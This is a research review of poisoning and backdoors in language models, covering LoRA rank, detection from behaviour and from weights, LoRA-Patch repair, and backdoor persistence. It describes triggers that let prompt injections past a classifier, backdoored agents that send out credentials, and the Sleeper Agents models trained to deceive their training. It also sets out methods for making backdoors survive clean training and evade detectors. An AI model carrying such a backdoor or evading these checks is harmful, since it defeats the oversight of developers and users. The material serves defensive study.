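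Larger models generally showed bigger increases. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful questions (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). For harmful questions, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on a 0-to-1 scale, assuming the regression used natural logarithms. Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, possibly because its smallest model was unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the code result was also significant, but the team singled out that series only after seeing the results.

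Part of this trend may reflect writing ability, because the scores depend on how specific and convincing an answer is, or how well written the code is, as well as on the poisoned behaviour. Subtracting the pre-fine-tuning score doesn't fully correct for this, because a model that refuses a harmful question scores low however capable it is. Once poisoning removes the refusals, a more capable model's score can rise further.

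Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by checking only whether the chosen content appears. Across 864 configurations, they found almost no correlation between model size and attack success (0.05 after accounting for the other factors, p = 0.129), compared with −0.40 for answer length and 0.46 for the task. However, they pool different model families, while Bowen and colleagues compare models within each series. Within families, Sun and colleagues' poem results look more like Bowen and colleagues' results. Average success for Qwen-2 was 30.1% at 3 billion parameters, 37.1% at 7 billion, 52.2% at 14 billion and 47.6% at 32 billion. Gemma 2 again showed the opposite trend, with success falling slightly from 38.4% to 35.8%.

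Li and colleagues also found no steady trend with model size, but they tested only three base models, with 1, 3 and 4 billion parameters, from two families. That range is too narrow to show much about the effect of size. Their results do show that other factors can matter a lot. In a test of backdoors in agents, 31 poisoned examples out of 187 gave a success rate of 90% in Llama-1B, 20% in Llama-3B and zero in Qwen-4B. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3B reached 70%, which is 50 percentage points higher than the base model of the same size and family.

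| Study | Models | Poisoned examples | Measure of success | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 3 from one family, 0.77–11 billion parameters | 100 in the targeted test | Targeted inputs misclassified | Larger models more susceptible, but not to general degradation |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 from eight series, 1.5–72 billion | 25–100 of 5,000 | Increase in a score for both behaviour and quality | Larger models usually more susceptible |
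| Sun and colleagues | 12 from five families, 2–32 billion | 10, plus 1,000 clean | Chosen content appears | No significant effect overall |
| Li and colleagues | 3 from two families, 1–4 billion | About 520 or 5,200 of 52,000 | Chosen code or brand appears | No steady trend |

Larger models within a family often seem somewhat easier to poison, but size seems to be a poor guide when comparing different model families or attacks. The pre-training experiments don't isolate size because larger models mostly also had more data. The number of poisoned documents needed could therefore stay constant because two effects cancel out, with larger models learning more from each poisoned document and the extra clean data slightly diluting its effect. None of these studies gives a developer reason to expect a larger model to be safer.

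## Does LoRA limit poisoning, and can a poisoned adapter be detected and repaired?

A LoRA adapter can shift a layer's output in only a few directions. In experiments, a low rank makes simple backdoors somewhat harder to plant but doesn't prevent them, so anyone who downloads an adapter still needs a way to check it. Running the adapter and examining its outputs is more dependable than inspecting its weights, because the traces that poisoning leaves in the weights differ between base models. Repair is harder than detection, and a method published in November 2026 only roughly halves the success of one type of backdoor.

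### Why a low rank might limit a backdoor

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how LoRA and full fine-tuning differ under poisoning. It begins with training-time robustness, meaning how little a model's weight updates change when someone alters its training examples. Suppose one training step changes the weights by Δθ on clean data and by Δθ′ on a poisoned copy. The measure is the average size of the difference, ‖Δθ − Δθ′‖, over training steps and datasets, and a small average means a robust model. Calculating this directly is impractical because the difference changes at every step and some weights matter much more than others.

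The team therefore turns to the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similarly two examples move the weights. Each example has a gradient, a list of how much the model's output would change if each weight moved slightly. The kernel for two examples x and x′ is the inner product of their gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

The kernel value is large when both gradients are long and point the same way, so that learning from one example strongly changes the output for the other. It is zero when the gradients are at right angles, so that learning from one example does not change the output for the other. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, so it needs to be calculated only once. Liang and colleagues compute it for a clean example and its poisoned version, and take a larger value to mean lower robustness.

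LoRA changes the kernel through the matrix A. The matrix B starts at zero, so at first only A affects how the adapter learns. Let u and u′ be the inputs that a layer receives for the two examples. Under full fine-tuning, the layer adds u · u′ to the kernel. Under LoRA it adds (Au) · (Au′), the similarity that remains after A has squeezed each input down to r numbers. The difference between the two is

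uᵀ(AᵀA − I)u′

where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of AᵀA give its strength along each of the layer's independent input directions, and at most r of them are above zero. With the usual random starting values for A, those r eigenvalues average 1/3. In a layer with 4096 inputs, a rank-16 adapter therefore starts out learning along 16 directions at about a third of full strength, and not at all along the other 4080. Full fine-tuning learns along all 4096 at full strength. The two methods become equivalent in this theory only if the rank equals the number of inputs and A starts with larger random values.

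Liang and colleagues also argue that LoRA gives a simpler, "smoother" fit. They claim that two summary measures of how sharply the model responds to changes in its weights are always lower for LoRA. The claim can't hold for every version of one measure, Rényi entropy. Its formula divides by 1 − α, where α is a number the analyst chooses, so the inequality reverses when α is above 1. The argument about the number of directions doesn't depend on this claim.

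LoRA should resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning does but untargeted poisoning worse, and raising the rank should reverse both effects. A backdoor requires the model to treat an input and its triggered copy differently, so the model has to learn from the two along largely separate directions, and an adapter with few directions has less room for that. Wrong labels do most damage when they push the weights along the same directions as the clean examples, and this overlap is hard to avoid when there are few directions. The step from these observations to the prediction about LoRA is an informal argument rather than a theorem.

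The theory also greatly simplifies training. It assumes an infinitely wide network with random starting weights and a kernel that never changes, whereas real models are finite and start from pre-trained weights. The main comparison lets LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in just one layer, although an appendix extends it to all linear layers. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that some fine-tuning of language models behaves roughly as if the kernel were fixed. However, the theory predicts that smaller starting values in A make untargeted poisoning worse, but in their own tests smaller values made almost no difference. They suggest that A changes during training, so its starting values don't determine the kernel for long.

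### What tests of LoRA and rank have found

The main experiments used BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on six binary classification tasks, with a default LoRA rank of 8 and five runs of each setting. The untargeted attack flipped the labels of randomly chosen training examples. LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, slightly on a sentiment task and more clearly on two tasks about matching questions, and the gap widened as the share of flipped labels grew. Against a simple trigger-word backdoor, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on two tasks, by up to 30%, and about equally well on a third.

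Results for four other backdoor attacks varied more. When test inputs carried a trigger based on writing style, accuracy was 86% with LoRA and 75% with full fine-tuning. Under an attack with several triggers, it was 89% and 83%. A clean-label attack barely affected either method. An attack that worked through the instruction reduced accuracy to 53% with LoRA and 51% with full fine-tuning, little better than guessing.

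The team also varied the rank from 4 to 512, which hardly changed accuracy on clean data. Adapters below a certain rank (about 16 on the sentiment task) did noticeably worse with flipped labels, while higher-rank adapters were more vulnerable to the backdoor. Both results fit the theory, but the learning rate also differed. The team trained low-rank adapters at ten times the rate it used for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest that a higher learning rate makes backdoors easier to plant, so this difference is unlikely to explain why low-rank LoRA resisted them. It might explain some of the extra damage from wrong labels.

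*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) offers a competing theory, based on the opposite observation that LoRA copes with wrong labels better than full fine-tuning does. It proves that an adapter of rank r cannot memorise every possible assignment of labels once the number of examples exceeds roughly r(d + k − r), where d and k are the dimensions of the matrix. An adapter that can't memorise individual wrong labels has to learn the general pattern instead. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, the threshold is about 131,000 examples, ignoring constants, so the theorem has little relevance to small fine-tuning sets. Neither theory settles whether LoRA helps or hurts with wrong labels, which probably depends on the amount of data and the difficulty of the task.

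In newer models, LoRA and full fine-tuning seem similarly vulnerable to backdoors. Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of an instruction dataset to make Llama-3.2-3B comply with harmful requests. Three attacks succeeded 87% to 93% of the time with full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% with LoRA. The percentages are consistent with a test of 99 prompts, which would make the gaps six, four and two prompts. For targeted poisoning without a trigger, *PoisonForge* had found LoRA far more vulnerable than full fine-tuning, though the learning rates differed there too. Developers shouldn't choose LoRA as a defense against poisoning.

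The effect of rank has more support. *Poison with Style* (2026) planted a backdoor that made a code model write vulnerable programs, and found that the backdoor succeeded more often as rank increased from 4 to 32. The clearest test is in Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026).

### Twenty-five poisoned examples in a small classifier

Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that another model will read. The backdoor made an adapter label injections as benign when they followed a trigger phrase, so an attacker who knew the phrase could get past the filter. Lelle added varying numbers of poisoned examples to a training set of 546 clean ones. The test set had 60 injections.

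At rank 16, the attack went from useless to reliable over a narrow range. Lelle repeated part of the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family:

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5 billion parameters | Attack success, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% (one run) |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

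The other figures are averages of three runs. The smaller model's clean accuracy stayed at about 95% to 97% throughout. Attack success varied most between runs when there were 18 to 22 poisoned examples. Lelle attributes this to which injections the attacker happened to poison, but the adapter's random starting values and the order of the training data also changed with each run. The larger model was easier to poison, as other studies have often found when comparing models within a family.

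Lelle then kept the number of poisoned examples at 25 and varied the LoRA rank. At rank 8, the backdoor's average success rate was 53%, with similar results across the three runs. At ranks 16 and 32, it was 100%. The lower rank weakened the backdoor with little effect on clean accuracy, which was about 95% to 96% at all three ranks.

This result agrees with Liang and colleagues' prediction that a lower rank gives more resistance to backdoors. It doesn't test the rest of their theory, because Lelle tried neither full fine-tuning nor untargeted poisoning. The result also suggests that the protection is modest. At rank 16, the attack reached a similar success rate (56%) with 19 poisoned examples, so halving the rank meant the attacker needed only about six more. Lelle didn't try more than 25 at rank 8, but an attacker who could add a few more might well overcome the protection.

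Liang and colleagues recommend the lowest rank that still performs well on the task. A classifier like Lelle's would lose little by this. The advice suits developers with messy data less well, because the same team found that wrong labels do more harm at low ranks, and labelling mistakes are much more common than attacks. Another option is the version of LoRA proposed in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), which adds constraints on training and kept attack success low over a broad range of ranks in a small classifier.

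### What the adapters learned to respond to

To detect a backdoor by testing, a defender needs to know which inputs might trigger it. The trigger phrase was a citation of a technical standard, and Lelle tried dozens of other phrases on the finished adapters. The 1.5-billion-parameter adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples also let through 92% of injections after other citations from the same series of standards, but only 20% after similarly worded citations of other bodies' standards. The adapter had learned to respond to one rare token in the phrase, and the phrase's structure had little effect.

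A different base model, Llama 3.2 1B, learned something else from the same training data. Lelle trained three poisoned adapters for it, and two acquired a strong backdoor. Those two responded to the phrase's first word, which is common in English. They let through 84% to 90% of injections after phrases that began with that word, and 6% to 10% after other phrases. The first group included a string of rare, meaningless words whose first letters happened to form the same token as the common word.

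Lelle also trained adapters with a second trigger, about twice as long and made mostly of common words. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this trigger averaged a 79% success rate with 25 poisoned examples. Only close variants of the whole phrase activated the backdoor, so other probes had almost no chance of finding it. Nobody yet knows how to predict which part of a trigger a given model will respond to.

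### Detecting a backdoor from behaviour

Lelle's first detector places a set of probe phrases in front of known injections and counts how often the adapter calls the result benign. Write r(p) for that share with probe p. The detector then calculates two numbers:

outlier gap = largest r(p) − average r(p)

mean attack rate = average r(p)

A backdoor that responds to very few phrases produces a large gap between the most effective probe and the average, and one that responds to many raises the average. For instance, an adapter trained on 20 poisoned examples let through 53% of injections after the most effective probe and 9% on average, a gap of 44 percentage points. A clean adapter's gap was about 2 points.

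Lelle set the alarm thresholds using four clean adapters and 30 whose training data included 15 to 24 poisoned examples, choosing the lowest thresholds that flagged none of the clean adapters. The standard measure of such a detector is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

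The detector had an AUC of 1 when the probes included the trigger, and still did when Lelle removed the trigger but kept other citations from the same series. When Lelle removed those citations too, the AUC fell to about 0.92, and the two measures caught 25 and 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters. Every adapter they missed was trained on 19 or fewer poisoned examples, a range where the backdoor itself was unreliable.

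The same thresholds worked on the 7-billion-parameter model. The clean adapter's gap was 1.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the smaller model. Each of the six poisoned adapters tested had a gap of at least 38 points. The detector also classified all four Llama adapters correctly. It probably transfers because it measures a share of outputs, which means the same thing in any model. A clean classifier of either size almost never changes its answer because of an irrelevant phrase.

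The detector's main weakness is that it relies on probes related to the trigger. The probes included no phrases related to the second trigger, and the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, while a clean one had 2.9. The mean attack rate did a little better, flagging two of the three poisoned adapters and leaving the third on the threshold. A defender can't count on guessing a phrase close to the trigger, and an attacker could choose a trigger that standard sets of probes don't cover.

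The method also requires the defender to know what bad output looks like. This is easy for a security filter with two labels, where the obvious failure is labeling an injection as benign. It is much harder for an adapter that writes text, because the attacker might want it to praise a brand, insert faulty code or do something else nobody has thought to check for.

Methods that search for the trigger could reduce the guesswork. In a small trial on three clean and three poisoned adapters, Lelle found that a simple version of Neural Cleanse, an older search method, separated the two groups perfectly. STRIP, another established method, mixes extra text into an input and treats an unusually steady answer as a sign of a backdoor. The clean adapters gave the steadier answers, so STRIP rated all three as more suspicious than the poisoned ones. Defenders who borrow a method from image classifiers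 should check that its assumptions hold for their model.

### Detecting a backdoor from the weights

Inspecting the weights would avoid the need for probes altogether. For each matrix that the adapter modifies, Lelle's second detector calculates

‖BA‖ / √(d × k)

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA, and d and k are the matrix's dimensions. This is the typical size of an entry in the correction. An adapter for the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 196 such matrices, and the detector takes the standard deviation of the 196 values. A high result means that training changed some matrices much more than others.

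On the same 34 adapters, this number separated the groups perfectly. The clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the poisoned ones, including those the behavioural detector had missed, ranged from 1.062 to 1.119. But Lelle had tried 19 statistics against only four clean adapters, so the best one could look better than it really was.

A plausible reason for the pattern is that poisoning enlarged the corrections more in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, than in the attention part, which combines information across tokens. The increases were about 2% to 3% and 0.4% to 1.4%, respectively. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter on triggered injections while replacing some of its internal results with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the results of one feed-forward matrix in four consecutive layers, a little past the middle of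 the model, cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Replacing those of an attention matrix never brought it below 47%. The test covered only one pair of adapters, but it links the backdoor to the feed-forward part, where poisoning had also enlarged the corrections most.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC of the weight detector fell from 1.00 to 0.65. Lelle's measurements show why:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
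|---|---|---|
| Average shift caused by poisoning (× 0.000001) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (× 0.000001) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Shift divided by standard deviation | About 4 | About 0.25 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the larger model, poisoning changed the weights less and the random choices made at the start of training changed them more, so the effect of the poison was hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between training runs. More clean adapters would not have helped, because the clean and poisoned ranges overlapped. None of the 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70, and the best caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

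A weight detector that works for one base model and adapter rank can fail for another. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic performed close to chance, while the average size of the corrections separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. On the original model, the threshold for rank 16 would have missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but would still need several trusted adapters of the same rank and base model to calibrate the detector.

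Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, report much better results. Their detector looks at how an adapter spreads its changes over the independent directions available to it. Each direction has a strength, called a singular value, and one of the detector's measures is

largest singular value / sum of all singular values

The detector measures the share of an adapter's change that lies in its strongest direction. For a rank-16 adapter, this share would be 1/16 if all 16 directions changed equally, and close to 1 if nearly all the change were in one direction. The idea is that a simple rule linking one cue to one output needs only a single strong direction. The detector calculates this share and four related measures for each of four attention matrices in one layer, then combines the 20 numbers into a score.

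It classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Lelle, however, had found that most measures of this kind were little better than chance. The type of backdoor may explain the disagreement, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe poisoned adapters that produce a fixed word after a trigger, a simpler task than overriding a classifier's judgement. They also trained a separate detector for each family on 500 adapters already labelled as clean or poisoned, and used the same two triggers for training and testing. The result shows that the detector recognises new adapters made by familiar attacks. Defenders have less reason for confidence if the attack is unfamiliar or the attacker knows how the detector works.

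*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) compares weights and behaviour more directly. A language model reviewed each adapter, first from a one-page summary of its weight changes and then from a one-page comparison of outputs. It flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters using the weight summaries but 41 using the output comparisons, which also produced one false alarm among 48 clean adapters. The weight summaries failed partly because one of their tables covered feed-forward matrices, while these adapters had changed only attention matrices. According to the paper, the result doesn't rule out detecting backdoors from weights. For now, a weight check is a first screen that takes little compute if it has been calibrated for the exact base model and rank, but adapters that pass should still undergo behavioural tests.

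### Steering a poisoned adapter back towards refusal

The safest response to a suspicious adapter is to discard it and train a replacement on trusted data. But a user may have no suitable data, or may only vaguely suspect an adapter that works well. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The repair needs a trusted base model and small sets of harmful and harmless prompts, but not the trigger or any poisoned examples.

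The method works on activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a prompt. Let h(x) be the activation at a given layer for prompt x. The refusal direction at that layer is

r = average h(x) over harmful prompts − average h(x) over harmless prompts

It points from the activations typical of harmless requests towards those typical of harmful ones. Earlier research found that moving activations along such a direction makes a model more likely to refuse. LoRA-Patch calculates the direction twice, once for the base model and once with the adapter attached, and scales each to length 1. Call the results b (base) and c (with the adapter). The displacement caused by the adapter is

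1 − b · c

which is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter trained on clean data moved the direction moderately, and five backdoored adapters moved it considerably further.

The repair then splits off the part of c that is at right angles to b and scales that to length 1 as well:

o = c − (b · c)b

ô = o / ‖o‖

Finally, while the model is answering a prompt, the patch adds a fixed amount of each direction to the activation:

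new h = h + 1.1b + 0.6ô

In a simplified two-dimensional case with b = (1, 0) and c = (0.8, 0.6), the displacement is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The part of c at right angles to b is (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1) after scaling. The patch therefore adds (1.1, 0.6) to every activation at that layer. The larger component is along b, the base model's refusal direction, and the smaller one adjusts for how the adapter has changed that direction.

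LoRA-Patch doesn't change the weights of the base model or the adapter, so the backdoor remains and the user has to keep the patch running. Because of the scaling, the adjustment is the same size however far the adapter is displaced, and whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. The patch therefore nudges the model towards refusal in general and has no mechanism for recognising the trigger.

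Huo and colleagues trained adapters on school-level maths problems, with 5% of the data poisoned by one of five attacks, and then repeated the tests with multiple-choice questions that require common sense. These are the average attack success rates over the five attacks:

| Base model | Maths adapter, before and after | Common-sense adapter, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% → 39% | 74% → 42% |
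| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 40% | 75% → 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% → 50% | 79% → 71% |

On the maths task, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell only from 72% to 70%. Three other defences did little to protect that model. CROW, which fine-tunes on clean data to make the model's internal processing more consistent, left attack success at 75%, while ordinary fine-tuning and pruning each raised it slightly. LoRA-Patch took about 15 seconds to prepare and changed the maths accuracy of unpoisoned adapters by less than two percentage points, so a user could apply it without first confirming that an adapter was poisoned.

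The result depends heavily on which layers are steered. Huo and colleagues steer the last eight of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. Steering the first eight, or all 32, raised attack success to 100% and reduced maths accuracy to zero. A model this broken may be scored as successfully attacked merely because its answers contain no refusal. Steering layers 9 to 16 reduced both attack success and accuracy to zero, so it would look like a perfect defence if only attack success were measured.

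### What the remaining 39% means

After the patch, an average of nearly two in five harmful requests with the trigger still succeeded on Llama-3-8B, ranging from 22% for a simple trigger word to 56% for a trigger based on a topic. That rate is far too high for the patch to be the only security measure, because someone who knows the trigger can try again with a different request or wording. If attempts were independent, three tries against the patched model would succeed at least once about 77% of the time, the same as a single try against the unpatched model.

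Some of the remaining 39% reflects the choice of harmless prompts. In the main tests these were maths problems, which differ from harmful requests in subject as well as harmfulness, so the calculated direction may reflect both differences. When Huo and colleagues used general instructions instead, average attack success fell to 23% and accuracy averaged 71%. Stronger steering also helped. Against the simple trigger word, the strongest setting cut attack success to 10%, but it lowered maths accuracy to 66%.

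An attacker who expects the defence can weaken it by also training the backdoored adapter to keep its refusal directions close to the base model's. In the team's test of this attack, the patch reduced average attack success only from 79% to 62%, and the adapters performed just as well on maths. The same training presumably makes a poisoned adapter harder to detect from the displacement that LoRA-Patch measures.

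All of these tests concern backdoors that switch off refusal, so Li and colleagues' warning about defences built around the wrong harmful behaviour applies here. There is no obvious reason why pushing activations towards refusal would correct Lelle's classifier, which should output a label, and doing so might only make other models less helpful. The accuracy tests can't rule out this loss of helpfulness, even for the backdoors that Huo and colleagues studied, because maths and common-sense questions rarely prompt a refusal. A useful next test would measure how often a patched model refuses legitimate requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix.

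## Does the poison survive later training?

Poison often survives later training, at least in part. Clean fine-tuning usually weakens a simple backdoor and sometimes erases it, but an attacker can build one that lasts. Some reinforcement learning even makes a dormant backdoor much stronger. This matters most to developers who start from a downloaded model, because they control only the later training.

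### Why clean training might or might not erase a backdoor

Suppose the hotel company downloads a backdoored classifier and fine-tunes it on its own clean reviews. None of those reviews contains the trigger, so no example directly trains the classifier to ignore it. But the weights that carry the backdoor also help classify ordinary reviews, so fine-tuning changes them and may weaken the backdoor as a side effect.

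Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with an approximation for a single update. The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs, and the clean loss is low when it does its ordinary task well. Each loss has a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. Call these g_b (backdoor) and g_c (clean). One clean update with learning rate η changes the backdoor loss by about

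−η (g_b · g_c)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, clean training lowers the backdoor loss and so strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, clean training weakens it. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the gradients and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

### Backdoors built to persist

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model refuse to answer when a film review contained the trigger. The team fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, then on coding and maths problems with some clean reviews mixed in. These are the attack success rates at release, after the first round and after the second:

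| Type of backdoor | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger made of rare tokens | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Trigger chosen for high initial success | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| Trigger chosen for persistence | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

On the smallest model, the persistent backdoor still worked 99% of the time after later training. The paper reports losses of 50% to 70% for earlier methods, but the results vary much more than that. On the two larger models, simple backdoors almost disappeared, while edited ones survived but had worked only about half the time from the start.

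The persistent backdoor made the 1.5-billion-parameter model noticeably worse at maths. After the second round, the model solved 41% of the problems, compared with 59% for a model with no backdoor and 54% to 55% for the other backdoored versions.

Cui and colleagues attribute a backdoor's persistence to the alignment between its gradients and those from clean data. For a simple backdoor, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 70%. For the persistent one, the similarity was 0.60 and attack success stayed at 100%. Two backdoors are weak evidence for a general rule. The one-step formula also predicts that clean training would strengthen the simple backdoor, because a similarity of 0.20 is still positive. The mismatch may be because the team measured gradients at the model's final layer of token representations, not over its weights.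 The similarity can also change during training.

The paper also derives a bound. In words, the backdoor loss after fine-tuning is at most its starting value, plus a penalty that grows with the square of the total weight change, minus a term that grows with both the weight change and the cosine similarity. Better alignment therefore limits how far the backdoor can weaken. The proof assumes that:

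- fine-tuning does not raise the clean loss;
- the gradients and the total weight change stay below fixed sizes;
- the losses never change too steeply;
- the network's activation functions are linear or softmax.

The last assumption doesn't fit the feed-forward layers of the Qwen and Llama models in the experiments. Even with perfect alignment, the bound rules out weakening only when the weight change is small enough that the last term exceeds the penalty. The bound also contains constants that nobody has estimated, so it can't predict how much of a given backdoor will survive.

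### Strength matters as well as alignment

Zhan and colleagues studied larger models that work as software-engineering agents. Their backdoor made an agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. Clean supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 recordings of successful work cut attack success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When the attacker trained the backdoored model further before release, to make the backdoor stronger and better aligned, the same clean training left attack success at 21%, 74% and 37%.

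This team measured alignment over the weights, and the signs agree with the one-step formula. In all three models, the clean gradient pushed slightly against the ordinary backdoor and slightly towards the refined one. Initial strength also had a large effect. Among variants with near-zero alignment, the initially weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate after clean training and the strongest kept up to 95%.

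The team also adapted the trigger method of Cui and colleagues to the 7-billion-parameter agent, but this raised the backdoor's survival rate only from 40% to 52%. Near-perfect persistence in small classifiers may therefore not carry over to larger agents. These figures come from an earlier version of the experiment, in which some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's. When the team separated the two datasets, the ordinary backdoor's survival rate fell to 20%.

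Another 3,100 updates of clean training on the same recordings reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%. After a similar number of updates on tasks the model had not seen, it fell to 2%. New data may therefore remove more of a backdoor than repeated data does, although the new recordings, unlike the old ones, showed failed attempts.

Planting the backdoor in the largest of these models, which has 30 billion parameters, cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 34% to 7%. A developer might have noticed that drop without looking for a backdoor.

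### Training that prevents forgetting also protects backdoors

Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model worse at an old one. Developers have two common remedies. Replay mixes some of the old task's data into the new training, and freezing leaves part of the network unchanged. Cui and colleagues compared both with ordinary full fine-tuning, using their persistent backdoor in the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

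| Training on code and maths | Attack success | Accuracy on the old task | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Part of the network frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Both remedies preserved the backdoor along with the skill. Freezing leaves weights that may carry the backdoor unchanged, and replay keeps supplying clean gradients that happen to point in the same direction as the backdoor's. But replay doesn't protect every backdoor. The second round of the earlier experiments included replay, and the Llama backdoor chosen for its high initial success rate still fell from 77% to 29%. The risk to a developer is greatest when the old skill came from the same untrusted source as the backdoor.

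### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of persistence, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against it. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

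Anthropic's researchers planted these backdoors deliberately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study does not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own or estimate how common malicious releases are.

Later replications have produced less consistent results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes five versions of Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that had a backdoor making them repeat a hostile phrase. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers removed it from all three 70-billion-parameter versions and mostly removed it from one of the 8-billion-parameter versions, but somewhat reduced general ability. Nothing the team tried worked on the other 8-billion-parameter version.

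The team suspects that the pirate style worked because the model also used it to answer prompts containing the trigger. But when the team trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in clean training and returned later in the same training, for reasons the team could not identify. A single test after fine-tuning can therefore miss a backdoor that later returns. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, likewise found traces of an old trigger in a model's middle layers after its answers had returned to normal.

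Persistence also depended on the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) used to plant the backdoor. Training data derived from step-by-step reasoning made the backdoor less durable, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Durability showed no clear pattern with model size. The most durable backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, but another replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors in small models did not resist removal.

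### Full updates, adapters and merging

LoRA leaves the base model unchanged, so any backdoor in that model returns in full if the developer detaches a cleanly trained adapter. Even with the adapter attached, the backdoor may still work. Li and colleagues started from poisoned versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained either LoRA or another kind of small add-on module on two clean classification tasks. The attack success rate was between 99.7% and 100% in all eight tests.

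That experiment did not compare against full fine-tuning. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, full fine-tuning weakened the most durable backdoor more than LoRA did, but did not remove it. Full fine-tuning is probably a better choice than LoRA for a suspect base model, though the evidence is slight.

Merging adapters can also leave a backdoor intact. Li and colleagues combined a poisoned adapter that changed only feed-forward matrices with a harmless one that changed only attention matrices, and did no further training. With the combined adapters, Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 9–10% of harmful test prompts, down from 98–99%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about one percentage point. The two adapters changed different weights, so the harmless one did not overwrite the poisoned one. Adapters that change the same matrices might interfere with each other more, but Li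 and colleagues did not test this.

### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Clean preference tuning almost eliminated the fine-tuning backdoors in the experiments on sequential poisoning, but it had no effect on a different backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appeared. The team counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

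In the largest model, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had been low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, so clean training made the planted behaviour usable. The final rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. But when the trigger was a rare string, even the largest model's final rate was only 10.5%.

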